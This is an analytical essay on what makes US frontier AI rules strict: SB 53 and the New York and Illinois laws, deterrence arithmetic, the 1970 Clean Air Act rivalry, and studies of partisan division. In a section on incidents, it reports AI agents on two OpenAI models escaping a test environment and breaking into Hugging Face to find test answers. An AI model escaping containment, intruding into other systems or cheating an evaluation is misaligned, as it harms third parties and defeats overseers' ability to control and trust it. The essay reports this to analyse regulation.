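# How Party Competition, Advocacy and Public Fear Affect the Strictness of Frontier AI Regulation

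## Frontier AI rules and what makes them strict

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules governments place on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In September 2025 California adopted what the think tank Brookings calls the first enforceable American framework for such models. New York finalized the text of its own law in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. Congress has passed nothing comparable.

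The strictness of these rules has become a matter of party politics. Candidates court voters who worry about AI, advocacy groups warn of catastrophe, and companies spend money on elections. One theory is that this competition makes the rules stricter, because rivals try to propose tougher rules than each other. Another is that the result will be weak laws, voluntary pledges or no action at all. Testing either theory requires a working definition of "strict" and some knowledge of the institutions an American bill must pass through.

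### Which models and companies the rules cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That standard changes every few months, so lawmakers need a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks.

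A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or begins to. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that took in more than $500 million, together with their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. The law does not cover a bank that runs its customer service on somebody else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

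Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger. Using it lets a company know before training starts whether the law will apply, but a smaller, more efficient model may be just as capable as a larger one. California's legislators conceded in the bill that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and they required a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from January 2027.

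### The parts of stringency

Stringency is how much a rule requires of those it covers. The first of its five parts is coverage, meaning which developers, models and stages of a model's life the rule applies to. A law that applies only when a company offers a model to customers does not cover the months when the company's own staff use and test it.

Developers' duties can be roughly ranked by strictness. The least strict rules require a developer to publish its safety plan and a report on each new model. Stricter rules add mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities and a duty to report serious incidents to the state. Next come audits, in which an outsider checks whether the developer did what it promised. Licensing is the strictest because the developer may not release the model, or perhaps even train it, without permission. SB 53 ranks low in strictness. According to a California Assembly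 committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published plan, which gives a cautious company some reason to promise little.

An authority may also have the power to stop a model, either in advance through a licence or afterwards through an emergency order. A licence requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, whereas an emergency order requires the state to show that it is dangerous. In November 2026 the administration of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed an emergency power of this kind, which the state does not currently have. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or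 a serious risk of lost control, and an order would take effect immediately while a court reviewed it.

California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The last part, the capacity to enforce, is harder to judge from a statute. Whoever studies the reports needs staff, technical skill and the legal right to demand documents. New York is setting up an office to oversee the large developers and has opened a $55 million university centre to evaluate models independently, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

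These parts do not add up to a single score. One law is plainly stricter than another if it requires at least as much on every part and more on some. Illinois's law roughly meets that test against California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core duties in it, plus a yearly independent audit and stronger protection for whistleblowers. New York's law is harder to compare with California's. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, but it has no whistleblower provisions, so which law is stricter depends on how much weight one gives to each difference.

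A state can also pass many AI laws, on a wide range of subjects, without making its frontier AI rules stricter. California has passed more AI bills than any other state, but many of them concern children, workers or data centres. A chatbot rule for minors, for example, does not change what a developer must do before releasing a frontier model.

Stringency is also different from effectiveness, which is whether a rule reduces harm. A strict licence could be useless if it is based on the wrong tests. Defenders of mild disclosure laws, such as SB 53, argue that these laws could do a good deal by giving later legislators better evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that acting early risks entrenching bad policy, while waiting leaves society exposed. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026),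 John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### One developer under three laws

Larkfield, an invented developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue, is about to release a model that it expects to earn $600 million in the first year. Every figure in this example is made up except the statutory fines.

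Under a publication duty, Larkfield hires ten specialists at $400,000 each to write its safety plan and model reports, for a total of $4 million, or 0.2% of revenue. Outsiders can then compare what the company promised with what it published. For example, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to. The duty can expose a false statement or a broken promise, but it cannot delay or block a model's release.

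Suppose Larkfield's plan promises a two-week safety test, and the delay would cost $23 million in lost sales. If Larkfield skips the test, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, about four and a half hours of the company's revenue. A company that considered only the fine would skip the test, so the rest of the deterrence has to come from bad publicity, whistleblowers and the prospect of other lawsuits.

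A yearly audit costs Larkfield perhaps another $5 million in fees and staff time. The auditor reads internal records and can find the missing test, which the public could not. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this step as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The audit changes the probability, *p*, that Larkfield's violation is discovered. The fine alone deters only if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. If the audit raises *p* from 10% to 80%, the expected fine rises from $100,000 to $800,000, still far below the $23 million gain. Even at 80%, the fine would have to exceed about $29 million to deter Larkfield. An audit duty with small fines is therefore weaker than it looks, and the audit may come months after the release.

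Under a licensing rule, Larkfield can't release the model without approval, so it no longer gains anything by skipping the test. A licence can therefore keep a dangerous model off the market, provided the tests can detect the danger. If the authority takes three months to decide and customers go elsewhere in the meantime, Larkfield loses $150 million, or 7.5% of its revenue. If the authority refuses the licence, Larkfield loses the whole $600 million. The main objection to licensing is that it imposes the same delay on harmless models and the people who would have used them.

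Even a licence can miss some risks if it applies only at release. In July 2026, software agents running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to the test. A release-only licence would not have covered the unreleased model.

### Strict on paper, weak in practice

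The same incident showed how much a rule's strictness can depend on a definition. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a state official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack, in which an AI system broke into another company, "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls, that this happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and that it demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In many cases, nobody can tell whether all these conditions are met without the information that a report is meant to provide. New York and Illinois copied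 the definition. Even when an incident must be reported, the law requires little more than a date and a short description.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it.

Audits also have a weakness, because the developer usually picks and pays the auditor. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes that testimony and describes a proposal to have the state assign auditors instead. There may also be too few auditors. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, legislators once planned to require audits but delayed the requirement until 2030 so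 that the profession could grow.

Regulation can also be stricter in practice than the text of frontier AI rules suggests. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the claim rests on a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. A determined enforcer may achieve more with an old law of this kind than with a new one written for AI, though no court has yet ruled on the suit.

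### What politics can produce

A campaign for or against frontier rules can end in six ways:

- A strict law puts heavy duties on developers, such as audits or a licence, and gives an authority the means to enforce them or to stop a model.
- A mild law binds developers but asks for little beyond disclosure and incident reports.
- A symbolic law lets its sponsors claim credit while companies go on as before, because it only orders a study, say, or has no penalty.
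- A voluntary pledge is a public promise by companies that no court can enforce.
- Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, with or without a federal rule to fill the space.
- Stalemate means that no proposal passes and existing law stays as it is.

The line between mild and symbolic laws is open to argument. SB 53 is mild rather than symbolic because it attaches a fine to not publishing safety plans, a practice that companies could otherwise drop at any time. A critic could still say the law changed little, since its preamble records that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily. Several outcomes can also hold at once. For instance, a stalemate in Congress over preemption leaves the state laws standing, which can please those who want stricter rules and frustrate those who want one national standard.

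### The American machinery

Elections for Congress usually have two stages. Voters choose each party's nominee in a primary, and the nominees then compete in the general election. Where one party dominates a district, the primary often decides the seat, and it usually draws fewer and more committed voters. A politician in such a district may therefore have more to fear from a rival in their own party than from the other party. In California, by contrast, all candidates for Congress appear on one primary ballot, and the top two advance regardless of party.

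A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money to influence elections, as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The law limits direct donations to candidates, so a company or wealthy donor who wants to spend millions on a race gives to a super PAC, which buys its own advertising.

To become federal law, a bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in the same form. A minority of senators can block a vote on most bills by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster, which takes 60 of the 100 senators to end. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Sponsors sometimes get around these obstacles by attaching their text to a bill that Congress is unlikely to reject, such as the yearly defence act. A majority that cannot pass laws can still use the committees it runs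 to summon executives and demand documents. Governors can also veto bills, as Newsom did in 2024 with a stricter predecessor of SB 53.

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, but Congress can choose how far to displace the states. It can set a floor, which lets states add duties, or a ceiling, which does not. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours as a floor, New York could still require them within 24 hours. A weak federal ceiling would lower the standard in any state that had gone further.

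As of December 2026, Republicans control both chambers of Congress, but Democrats take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their incoming majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The Senate majority is too small to end a filibuster alone, and the National Law Review notes that President Donald Trump, a Republican whose administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, keeps his veto until January 2029. *United States* (Tam) reports that federal safeguards for frontier models are largely voluntary and that bills to make them mandatory have not become law. Of the three comprehensive state laws, only California's is in force, so frontier developers must currently make public disclosures, report certain incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. New York's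 law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's audit requirement follows a year later. None of the three laws requires a licence. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reports that Governor Newsom wants the legislature to add outside oversight and an emergency shutdown power before he leaves office, within 30 days of his late November announcement.

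## How party rivalry can make a law stricter than either party wants

From January 2027 a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress. Power was divided the same way in 1970, when Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which required carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by roughly 90% within about five years. The Senate approved it unanimously (Manheim 2020, *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*).

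E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian tried to explain this in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985). They argued that President Richard Nixon, a Republican, and Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat who hoped to replace him, were in a "politicians' dilemma" in which each had to keep outdoing the other for the votes of people who cared about pollution. They concluded that the law was "more stringent than either of them would have preferred" (quoted in Daniels, Follett and Davis, *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, 2020).

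### From state rules to a bidding war in Washington

Elliott and his co-authors begin with the car industry, which wanted a federal law before environmentalists had much power to demand one. California set the country's first vehicle emission standards in 1961, and other states could follow with their own. A company selling cars nationwide would then have to build different cars for different states or build every car to the strictest standard. On this account, carmakers stopped opposing regulation itself and asked for a national standard to replace the states' standards. Congress passed a law on vehicle emissions in 1965, and in 1967 it barred every state except California from setting its own standards.

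The Cato Institute's *Why States, Not EPA, Should Set Pollution Standards* makes a similar point, arguing for less federal control on the grounds that states were already passing broader pollution laws in the 1960s and the first substantial federal steps thwarted the more aggressive state laws. But preemption protected carmakers only while federal standards were mild. Once Congress set the standard, competition in Washington to propose the stricter law could affect nearly every new car in the country.

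Growing public concern about pollution soon made such a war worthwhile. According to Distillations, a magazine about the history of science, the share of Americans who named pollution or ecology as one of the nation's most important problems rose from 1% in May 1969 to 25% two years later. Muskie had chaired the Senate's pollution subcommittee since 1963 and was nicknamed "Mr. Clean". He became the frontrunner for the 1972 Democratic presidential nomination after a scandal damaged Senator Ted Kennedy.

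Nixon made the first major proposal in February 1970, when he sent Congress a 37-point environmental programme that called for nationwide air quality standards. The 1967 law had let standards vary by region. Eight days later, 29 Republican and four Democratic senators sponsored a bill that included nationwide standards. In March the Senate received a more ambitious bill to rewrite the whole act.

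Muskie's subcommittee then went much further than Nixon had asked. It based air quality standards on public health alone and removed language about the technical feasibility of controls that was still in the Senate's bill the previous December. It also added firm deadlines, gave citizens a right to sue, and required the federal government to step in when a state failed to act.

Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turn Fifty* (2020) reports that Nixon supported the bill's basic features but considered vetoing it because of its requirements for carmakers. His aides persuaded him to sign it and seek amendments later. This is good evidence that the law was stricter than Nixon wanted.

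The evidence that Muskie got a stricter law than he wanted is weaker. In 1968 he warned Congress against "the straitjacket of Federal standards", and Daniels and colleagues think competition with Nixon may have helped to change his mind. But they also report that Muskie feared a national standard would be too low to protect vulnerable people. His opposition to federal standards therefore doesn't show that he wanted dirtier air, and he may have been happy with the final law.

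### The game in numbers

Suppose two parties each choose whether to back a mild law or a strict one. Both would rather not burden industry, so a mild law is worth 3 to each of them and a strict one is worth 1. If either party backs the strict law, it passes, because the other does not dare to block it. A party that is stricter alone also takes votes worth *e* from its rival. One party's payoffs are then:

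| | Rival backs mild law | Rival backs strict law |
|---|---|---|
| Party backs mild law | 3 | 1 − *e* |
| Party backs strict law | 1 + *e* | 1 |

If the rival backs the strict law, a party does better by backing it too whenever *e* is above zero, because 1 is more than 1 − *e*. If the rival stays mild, backing the strict law is better only when 1 + *e* is more than 3. Backing the strict law is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does only if *e* is above 2.

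If *e* = 3, a party that goes strict alone gets 4 and its rival gets −2. Both parties see this, so both go strict and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed mild. A party that then turns mild alone falls from 1 to −2. A firm agreement to stay mild would help them both, but each would have good reason to break it just before an election.

When *e* = 1, a party that goes strict alone gets only 2, so two mild parties have no reason to change position. Two strict parties have no reason to change either, since a party that switched to mild would get 0 instead of 1. The outcome depends on what each party expects the other to do.

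Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their places. Leeson (2006), in *How much benevolence is benevolent enough?*, uses a stag hunt to model politicians who partly care about the public but still serve special interests because they doubt that their colleagues will refuse to do so. Mistrust among politicians can thus produce weak rules as well as strict ones.

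Suppose also that one party loses an extra amount, *c*, by backing the strict law, perhaps because its donors would leave or its most committed voters would feel betrayed. If its rival is strict, this party gets 1 − *c* by following and 1 − *e* by staying mild, so it stays mild when *c* exceeds *e*. With *e* = 3 and *c* = 4, it would get −3 by following and −2 by staying mild. Its rival, which has no such loss, still backs the strict law because that gives it 4 rather than 3, so the parties take different positions. If *c* were only 2, the reluctant party would follow, since −1 is better than −2.

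Divergence also makes it harder to assume that a strict law will pass. A party whose donors or base punish strictness has good reason to veto the law if it can. If it does, and a mild law stays in force, the strict party gets a payoff of 3 + *e*, because it wins the votes without having to live with a strict law. Backing a strict bill that cannot pass is therefore attractive for any *e* above zero, which is why politicians do it so often. Political scientists call this position-taking.

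A bidding war of speeches and bills that have no chance of passing is therefore poor evidence of a politicians' dilemma. *Legislative Intent* (McNollgast 1994) distinguishes such "cheap talk" from actions that require some sacrifice from a politician, such as a committee's vote to send a bill to the full chamber. By that test, Nixon's signature is much stronger evidence than his promises, because he signed a bill he had considered vetoing.

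There is also evidence from outside the 1970 case that elections shape rules of this kind. List and Sturm (2006) studied environmental policy in the American states as a secondary policy that incumbents can use to attract voters. They found that electoral incentives strongly affected it, contrary to the common view that lobbying largely decides such policies. But in a state where more votes depend on a polluting industry than on clean air, each party tries to propose milder rules than the other.

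### What the archives change

Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016) gives the familiar account, in which Nixon set out to look greener than Muskie. Daniels and colleagues accept that the two sides were in an "arms race", but they revise this account in several ways, using White House and Senate records and interviews.

Nixon did not think he could win the contest. His adviser John Whitaker recalled in 1987 being told, "Don't try to 'out-clean' Mr. Muskie". That recollection might be unreliable, but it fits what Whitaker wrote in April 1970, when he said Nixon wanted a position between those of Muskie's Senate committee and its more conservative House counterpart. So Nixon was trying to limit the votes he lost on the issue.

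The two-choice game leaves out this middle option, but it is easy to add. Suppose the number of votes that shift depends on the gap between the parties' positions, and moving halfway reduces Nixon's loss from 3 to 1.5 without his having to match Muskie. To regain his full lead, Muskie then has to propose something stricter still. A politician can therefore make a law stricter even if he only aims to have the second-strictest position.

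Nixon and Muskie also competed over several parts of the law. Nixon's administration proposed national standards, one of the act's major innovations, while Muskie insisted that standards depend on health alone. Daniels and colleagues argue that Muskie's approach made a uniform standard hard to avoid, because a stricter limit in one region would seem to value the people there more highly. The final law combined both ideas, which made it stricter than it would have been with only one of them.

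Much of the bill's detail came from people who had no part in the presidential race. The subcommittee met behind closed doors, and its staff later said that lobbyists had little influence there. Daniels and colleagues credit Howard Baker, a Republican, and Thomas Eagleton, a Democrat, with much of the "technology forcing", meaning deadlines that industry could meet only by developing better equipment. Neither senator had a record as an environmentalist. The rivalry between Nixon and Muskie doesn't explain why these two senators wrote the bill as they did, though it may explain why a strong bill could pass.

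Muskie also had his own reasons to be tough on carmakers. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recalled that the companies had promised Muskie voluntary progress under an earlier law, and that Muskie came to believe they had lied. In September 1969 the government had settled a suit accusing carmakers of conspiring for more than a decade to hold back pollution controls. On this account, the strict deadlines were a response to broken promises, and Muskie might have wanted them even without a threat from Nixon.

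Two other accounts give rivalry an even smaller role. In one of them, *Origins of the Clean Air Act*, Ahlers (2015) argues that the law grew gradually out of the federal air pollution laws passed between 1955 and 1967. This helps explain where the law's regulatory mechanisms came from, but it explains less well why Congress moved from regional standards to national, health-based ones in only three years.

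*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* emphasizes competition between states. Older, heavily developed states were already moving towards controls, and a federal minimum let them impose some of the same burden on less developed states. This could explain why their representatives wanted a national minimum, but that minimum could have been quite low. Rivalry between politicians still seems to better explain why Nixon signed a bill that went further than he wanted.

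### Did voters act from principle or self-interest?

The law also poses a puzzle about voters. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups whose members each gain a little are hard to organise, because any member can enjoy the benefits without helping. Clean air benefits nearly everyone, while the cost of controls falls on a few industries, which have good reason to fight them, so a simple reading of Olson predicts that the industries will win.

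The legal scholar Daniel Farber concluded that self-interest could not explain the environmental laws of this period. He called the period a "republican moment", a phrase that refers to an old tradition of civic duty, not to the Republican Party. Schroeder's *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment* (1998) describes such a moment as requiring widespread public participation through social movements and voluntary associations, and a moral debate that appeals to the common good. Citizens then support a law because they think it is right for the country.

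Schroeder objects that Farber dismissed self-interest too quickly. Olson said only that large groups find it harder to organise, other things being equal, and large groups have something that small ones lack, which is votes. Schroeder uses a standard equation for the reward from voting. Writing *v* for the cost of going to vote, it is:

*R* = *pb* − *v* + *d*

Here *b* is what the voter gains if the preferred candidate wins, *p* is the chance that this one vote decides the election, and *d* is the satisfaction of taking part. Schroeder argues that *b* rose sharply in the 1960s. People learned more about the effects of smog and pesticides on health, and inflation-adjusted median family income grew from $27,384 to $37,485 over the decade, which increased demand for a cleaner environment. A popular movement could also raise *d* by making participation feel worthwhile.

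Even so, *p* is tiny in a national election. Schroeder's better argument is that many people were going to vote anyway, so they needed only a reason to prefer the candidate with the stronger environmental programme. They didn't have to be organised or believe that their own vote would decide the result. He also draws on a model by Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger, in which interest groups with money but no votes cannot shift policy against the wishes of well-informed voters.

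Schroeder roughly estimates the number of votes at stake. Seven national conservation groups had 124,000 members in 1960 and 819,000 in 1969, and by 1972 eleven groups had about 1.1 million. If four times that many people were willing to vote on the issue, they would be equal to 5% to 7% of the 73 million people who voted in 1968. In a survey he cites, 15% said they would probably not vote for a candidate whose environmental views they disagreed with. These figures make a large *e* plausible, although the multiplier of four is only an assumption and people do not always vote as they say they will.

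Schroeder claims only that self-interest could explain the laws. He admits that he has not shown why industry failed to stop them, and he believes that environmental laws also advance principles. The politicians' dilemma can arise whether voters act from self-interest or principle, since a candidate gains the same vote either way.

The politicians' motives matter more. If the moral debate had persuaded Nixon and Muskie, neither would have got a stricter law than he wanted, and there would have been no dilemma. Nixon considered a veto, which suggests that he was not persuaded. The evidence on Muskie fits a mixture of conviction and ambition at least as well as it fits the idea that he outbid Nixon reluctantly.

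### Does AI meet the same conditions?

The theory depends on six premises about voters, parties and the timing of costs. They fit AI in late 2026 unevenly.

The issue must be salient, meaning it must affect how people vote. In White House polling from 1971, the environment ranked behind only the Vietnam War and the economy among Americans' concerns. AI is somewhat salient, since candidates now court voters who worry about it, and the July attack on Hugging Face gave the worry a concrete example. But people can tell pollsters that AI frightens them and still vote on the cost of living. This premise therefore looks only partly true for AI. It is also the most important premise, because when *e* is small, two parties that want a mild law can both keep proposing one.

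Public opinion must also lean towards stricter rules, so that a party gains more voters than it loses by proposing them. In the 1971 polling, 77% of Americans favoured closing factories that continually broke pollution laws. Polls on AI likewise tend to find more support for safety rules than opposition, so this condition seems to hold for the general aim. It may not hold when voters are told about the drawbacks. When the White House's pollster asked about shutting down polluters even if many neighbours lost their jobs, support was only 45%. Voters might react similarly to an AI licence that delayed useful products or sent business abroad.

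A bidding war needs an issue on which voters don't already trust one party more. Otherwise the trusted party gains little by going further, and its rival may think the votes are out of reach. In 1970 both parties could credibly claim the environment as their issue. *The Political Economy of Environmental Regulation* (2020) finds substantial numbers of self-described environmentalists among the leaders and ordinary supporters of both parties into the mid-2000s. Neither party yet has a settled reputation on AI, so the condition still seems to hold, but it may not for long. Democrats govern all three states with comprehensive frontier laws, while Trump's administration has opposed binding safety mandates. The administration's opposition also raises *c* for Republicans who want strict rules, because they risk a fight with their own president.

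Party rivalry has this effect only if voters can't judge a law's details, since otherwise they could reward a well-designed mild law over a badly designed strict one. AI meets this condition, as few people could say whether California's definition of a "critical safety incident" should have covered the Hugging Face attack. But the same ignorance makes it easy to fake strictness. The Clean Air Act contained a number that anyone could understand, a 90% cut by 1975. AI has no such number, so a candidate can sound stricter than a rival by using a phrase such as "kill switch", without proposing a stricter rule.

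For party rivalry to make a law stricter, politicians should be able to claim credit for it before its costs arrive. Nixon and Muskie could both claim credit for the Clean Air Act in 1972, three years before the main deadline for cars. The politics changed as the costs came closer. Daniels and colleagues cite legal scholars who say that many states gave up ambitious emission goals after the 1973 oil embargo, and that Congress revised the law in 1977 after a period of high inflation and unemployment.

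In AI regulation, the delay depends on the type of rule. An audit requirement can take effect long after a law passes, as Illinois's does, whereas a licensing requirement could cost a developer money at its next release. The premise therefore seems to hold for audits but not for licensing, which gives companies a reason to fight licensing much harder.

The last condition is that no trusted group can vouch for a moderate law. A politician who accepts a compromise needs somebody to tell worried voters that it is good enough. According to Schroeder, Elliott and his co-authors thought that environmental groups were still too new in 1970 to do this, and that their absence from the bargaining helps to explain why the laws were so strict. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had plenty of public attention, but his investigators' attacks on Muskie that spring made it riskier for Muskie to compromise.

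This premise looks mostly false for AI. Ziosi and colleagues and John Bailey have already defended mild disclosure laws, so a candidate who wants one can cite respectable supporters. Frightened voters might not listen to them, though, particularly if a better-known group called the law a gift to the AI companies.

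## How AI rules become a dividing line between and within parties

Both parties can compete to look strict on AI only while neither has a fixed position on it. That was roughly the situation in the United States between 2017 and 2022, when both chambers of Congress formed AI caucuses and some state bills won wide bipartisan support. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines why the parties cooperated in those years and later began to diverge.

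They identify four partisan triggers, features of a proposal or debate that make legislators divide by party. One is how a sponsor defines the problem. If a bill presents AI as a cause of racial discrimination, legislators bring their existing disagreements about race to it. Software whose reasoning nobody can inspect is a newer problem, and neither party has an established position on it. Another trigger is the choice of policy tool. Few legislators object to a duty to notify people, but a proposal for a new agency revives the argument about the size of government.

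Who testifies on a bill can also divide legislators along party lines. When business associations oppose a bill and civil rights groups support it, legislators recognise the contest and take their usual sides, whereas academics have some credibility with both parties. A bill also takes on the politics of its policy area, so a debate about police software can turn into an argument about policing.

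Political scientists call a policy area with its own regular participants and customary arguments a subsystem. AI does not belong to any single subsystem, so a bill's sponsor can look for the one where the bill will meet the least resistance. Jacobson and her co-authors call this "subsystem shopping". For example, a bill to test frontier models before release could be presented as a national security, consumer protection or job protection measure, and would attract different allies in each case.

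### What state legislators wanted in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Most of the Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) also said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern.

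The parties differed much more over what the government should do. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted the government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving the government more AI expertise and capacity, which affects how well it can enforce frontier rules.

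These numbers are rough because the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even with a random sample of that size, the true gap on formal regulation could plausibly have been anywhere from 12 to 46 points, and the survey could easily have missed a 10-point gap on whether to regulate now. The sample also wasn't random, since legislators chose whether to reply. Republicans were overrepresented, and nobody from California took part.

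### Idaho's unanimous vote and Colorado's party-line vote

The same study examined four AI regulations that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 Idaho regulated pretrial risk assessments, software that scores defendants to help judges decide whom to release before trial. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Some supporters warned of racial bias, but one opponent replied that these systems didn't consider race. An association of defence lawyers said cash bail was the greater injustice.

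The bill's Republican sponsor then argued instead that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box", and legislators dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased. The final bill gave the public a right to inspect the documents behind the software, with no exception for trade secrets, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

The bill also benefited when a witness described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. This made the bill look like a rule about government technology and not only about crime. A trade group for bail insurers also helped draft it, because those companies lose customers when courts release more defendants without bail. That gave Republicans who usually listen to business a business reason to regulate.

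Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing had a very different reception. It required insurers to test their own systems for discrimination and report the results, but had no means of enforcement. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for radical changes. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

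Idaho and Colorado differed in too many ways for this contrast to show which trigger mattered most. Republicans controlled Idaho's legislature, Democrats controlled Colorado's, and the affected industries wanted opposite things. Two votes in Illinois offer a better comparison because both concerned hiring. In 2019 legislators from both parties voted to require employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person. It had no penalty, and a Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

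### Why broad support often means a mild rule

In most of these cases, the parties agreed on mild tools such as disclosure, notice and consent. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of this agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties voted for the same text but hoped for different things. A Democrat could see a notice requirement as a first step towards stricter rules, while a Republican could see it as a way to avoid them. One Illinois Democrat worried that notice alone would give employers cover to use AI without doing anything about discrimination.

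A large bipartisan majority is therefore poor evidence that a law is strict. A sponsor who needs votes from both parties may have to remove the strictest parts, as the sponsor in Idaho did, while a party that can pass a bill alone has less reason to compromise. This may help explain why mild disclosure rules spread more easily than licensing.

But a strict rule can also win broad support. In 2022 Colorado temporarily barred police and public schools from buying facial recognition technology and set interim rules for its use. Six academics supported the bill, an association of police chiefs favoured a pause, and only two witnesses, both from industry, testified against the bill. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill a year earlier voted for this one, even though it was stricter. Covering schools as well as police helped keep the bill from becoming another argument about crime.

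Frontier rules have some of the same advantages. Losing control of a powerful model is a new kind of problem, without decades of party conflict behind it. But a licensing agency would still provoke the dispute over the size of government.

Lawmakers could move a bill to a policy area where the parties agree more easily, but the resulting law might leave the frontier rules unchanged. According to the National Law Review, children's online safety and chip export controls have among the best chances of bipartisan support in the next Congress.

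The study is limited as evidence about frontier AI regulation. Its four cases all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and none concerned frontier models. Most of the rules applied to organisations that used AI rather than companies that built it. Developers were also poorly organised at the time, whereas they and their investors now spend heavily on elections. The study examined only bills that became law, so it left out any proposals that party conflict defeated.

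### How local officials changed their minds

Support for regulating AI rose among local US officials in both parties just after ChatGPT appeared. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16.

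This apparent agreement between the parties may reflect the wording of the question, which did not specify a kind of regulation. A Republican who wanted companies to disclose more and a Democrat who wanted them to obtain licences could both say yes. The state survey asked people to choose between formal regulation and milder oversight, so its 38% for Republicans is not comparable with the 68% here. Hatz and colleagues still found more support among Democrats than Republicans for a wide range of specific policies, including rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair". The two parties had similar expectations of AI's effects.

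So officials can share a fear and still disagree about the remedy. They may also have held their opinions weakly. In the two surveys together, more than half of respondents did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and most thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Such officials may change their minds when their party's leaders take a clear side.

### Republicans against Republicans

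By 2025 Republican leaders had taken a side on AI regulation, but many of the party's members had not followed them. President Trump and his allies among technology investors want a light national standard to replace state AI laws. They argue that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies while China catches up. According to Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*, the investor Peter Thiel of the software company Palantir has also claimed that strict AI regulation would help bring about the Antichrist.

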